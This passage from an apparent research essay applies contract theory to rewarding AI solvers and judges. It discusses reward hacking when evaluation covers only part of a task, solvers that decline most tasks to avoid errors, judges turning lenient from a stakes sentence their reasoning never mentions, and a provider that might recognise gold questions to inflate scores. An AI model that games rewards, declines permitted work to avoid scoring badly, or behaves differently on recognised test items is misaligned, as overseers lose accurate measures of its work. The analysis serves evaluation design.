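They tested this on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. Over the training run, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. The share stayed close to 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with no auditor. Each method was trained only once, so luck could explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

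Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On 400 new tasks, the solver wrote wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward. It was also right more often when it answered, but it declined so many tasks that it solved fewer overall than the fixed-reward solver. A solver could avoid all mistakes by declining every task, and one version without an auditor, which earned points for declining, came close to doing that.

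### Work that the reward leaves out

The reward may also cover only part of the job, as when a company scores a judge's verdict but not its explanation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to this problem. They assume that quality has several parts, the evaluation covers only some of them, the AI's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the AI's resources are limited. In their version, effort has no disutility and the AI always uses all of a fixed amount of computation, so it can misdirect its effort but cannot shirk.

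A parameter λ measures how much the model's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on goals it has already learned. Suppose a judge has 1,000 tokens to divide between a verdict and an explanation. The two matter equally, and the value of each is the square root of the tokens spent on it.

| λ | Tokens on the verdict | Tokens on the explanation | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | none |
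| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 990 | 10 | 23% |

Wang and Huang also define a distortion index for each part of the job as the part's weight in the model's behaviour divided by its true importance. At a λ of 0.5, the index is 1 for the verdict and 0.5 for the explanation. A developer who knows how the reward model scores each part could calculate the index in advance and see where quality will suffer, but would have to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

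Their fifth assumption is that tools interact, so an agent with more tools has many more ways to go wrong. If every pair of tools interacts, quality has 55 parts with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. An evaluation that covers five parts per tool would then cover 91% of the parts with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

The paper is entirely theoretical, and one of its claims seems too strong. Wang and Huang argue that an overall score covers only one part of quality because it is a single number. But the designer's objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the parts. If the reward equalled that sum, the AI would divide its budget exactly as the designer wanted. The distortion comes from leaving parts out or weighting them wrongly. Such errors are very common, but a designer can reduce them without scoring every part separately.

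### Is a reward really a contract?

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly. A reward gives a model an incentive to do something if training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely, whether or not the model ever reasons about rewards. On this view, contract theory is a tool for the designer. She can use the equilibrium formulas to work out what the auditor gains from auditing and what happens to the audits when the solver improves, which she would miss if she focused on the solver alone.

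However, the analogy can mislead about what happens after training. A contract takes people's preferences as given, and someone who works carefully for a bonus may stop when the bonus stops. Training changes the model itself, so its habits remain after the rewards end. A company mostly wants careful judgements on items that nobody will ever check, and whether it gets them depends on how the model extends what it learned to new cases. Contract theory doesn't cover that, or methods that have no counterpart for human workers, such as examining the model's internal computations.

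Wang and Huang's λ allows for some influence from habits, but their model doesn't explain where λ comes from. The analogy therefore seems most useful for predicting which behaviour a reward will favour on the items it covers, and much less useful for items it doesn't cover.

### Promising a finished model a reward

Some users write promises into their prompts, such as a tip for a correct answer. A promise like this could affect the model's work, even though nobody pays the tip and the model couldn't spend it, because models learn from human writing, in which people often try harder when more is at stake.

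In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, and various threats, affected the accuracy of five models. They ran each of 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times with each prompt. Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect, but accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by up to 36 percentage points. With 25 trials, luck typically makes a difference of 14 points on a question that a model gets right half the time, so we should expect a few swings as large as 36 points among so many comparisons.

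*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Promising the models money for each correct answer had no detectable effect. On some tasks they could hardly improve. Every model added perfectly, for example. The models with adjustable reasoning were also already on a high setting, with a cap on total output, so they had little room to work harder.

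A thousand dollars may have no value to a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) looked for rewards that models might value more. It asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups or adopting different policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other AI models compared the entries without knowing the condition under which each was written.

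| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models preferred outcomes had no detectable effect, but asking them for good work had a large one. Asking also produced longer texts, which the judges tended to prefer, so length may account for some of that effect. Even so, the experiment shows that the models could have done better work and that offering them a preferred outcome didn't get them to do it.

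*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that five older models responded more to incentives. Promising them $1,000 in the prompt made them report higher motivation and choose the task more often, but it had mixed effects on the quality of their work. For four of the five, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain. The most reliable effects were negative. Telling a model that a task was too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard made its work worse. This is close to instructing the model not to try, so the result fits well with the effect of a direct appeal.

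Telling an AI judge what is at stake may do harm. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses the same and changed only a sentence in the judge's prompt about the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient, and their written reasoning didn't mention the sentence. A principal who wants an already trained model to judge carefully should therefore ask for careful work directly, without offering a tip or mentioning the consequences.

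### What can the principal observe?

A principal who runs the model herself can see how long it reasons, which is like observing a human evaluator's effort, and can set a limit or a minimum. But the number of tokens measures what goes into a judgement, and the same number can produce very different accuracy. By Sreenivas and Larson's fitted curves, the larger Llama model reaches about 80% on the mathematics problems with 1,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek reasoning model, which uses 982 tokens before it gets anything right, reaches about 1% with the same number. In the Llama example, the seller's switch to the better model raised accuracy by 23 points and lowered the token count by about 100, so a buyer who paid for long reasoning would have rewarded the worse model.

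The gains from additional reasoning also shrink as the model uses more tokens. The larger Llama model gains about 10 points between 592 and 1,000 tokens, but can gain at most another 2 points after that. These curves are for solving problems, and judging someone else's solution may need more or less reasoning. A company can measure how reasoning length affects its own judge by running the judge on the same gold questions at several token limits.

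Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement between people, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

| When one judge is wrong, chance that the other is too | How often they agree | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, independent mistakes | 82% | 1.2% |
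| 60% | 92% | 6.5% |
| 100%, identical copies | 100% | 10% |

As the judges become more alike, they agree more often and their agreement means less, which also undermines payments for agreement.

The Qwen Team's results hint that runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Its judge checked whether programming tasks had clear instructions and whether the tests matched them, and the verdict was a majority vote among several runs of one model. With five votes instead of three, the judge's combined score for precision and recall fell from 93.8 to 93.2 on clarity and rose from 75.0 to 78.4 on whether the tests matched. If the runs made independent mistakes, two more votes should have raised a score near 94 to roughly 97. But the test set was small, with only 47 tasks whose tests really matched, and the team didn't measure how often the runs made the same mistake.

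Repeated items are even less useful for detecting effort. A model run without randomness gives the same verdict every time, whether it reasoned for a thousand tokens or none. If the model runs with randomness, the consistency of its verdicts mostly reflects the amount of randomness.

Gold questions with answer keys written by people avoid shared mistakes. They also work better for a fixed model than for a person in one respect, because the model doesn't get tired or compare notes with colleagues. If the model gets 90% of 300 gold questions right, its accuracy on similar items is probably between 87% and 93%, and the company doesn't need to pay a bonus to keep it there. The company does need to retest the model whenever the model or its settings change, and to keep the questions out of the training data.

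The incentive problem returns when a company buys evaluations from a provider. The provider could try to recognise the gold questions and send only those to its best model. As with annotators, this would raise the bonus the buyer has to pay.
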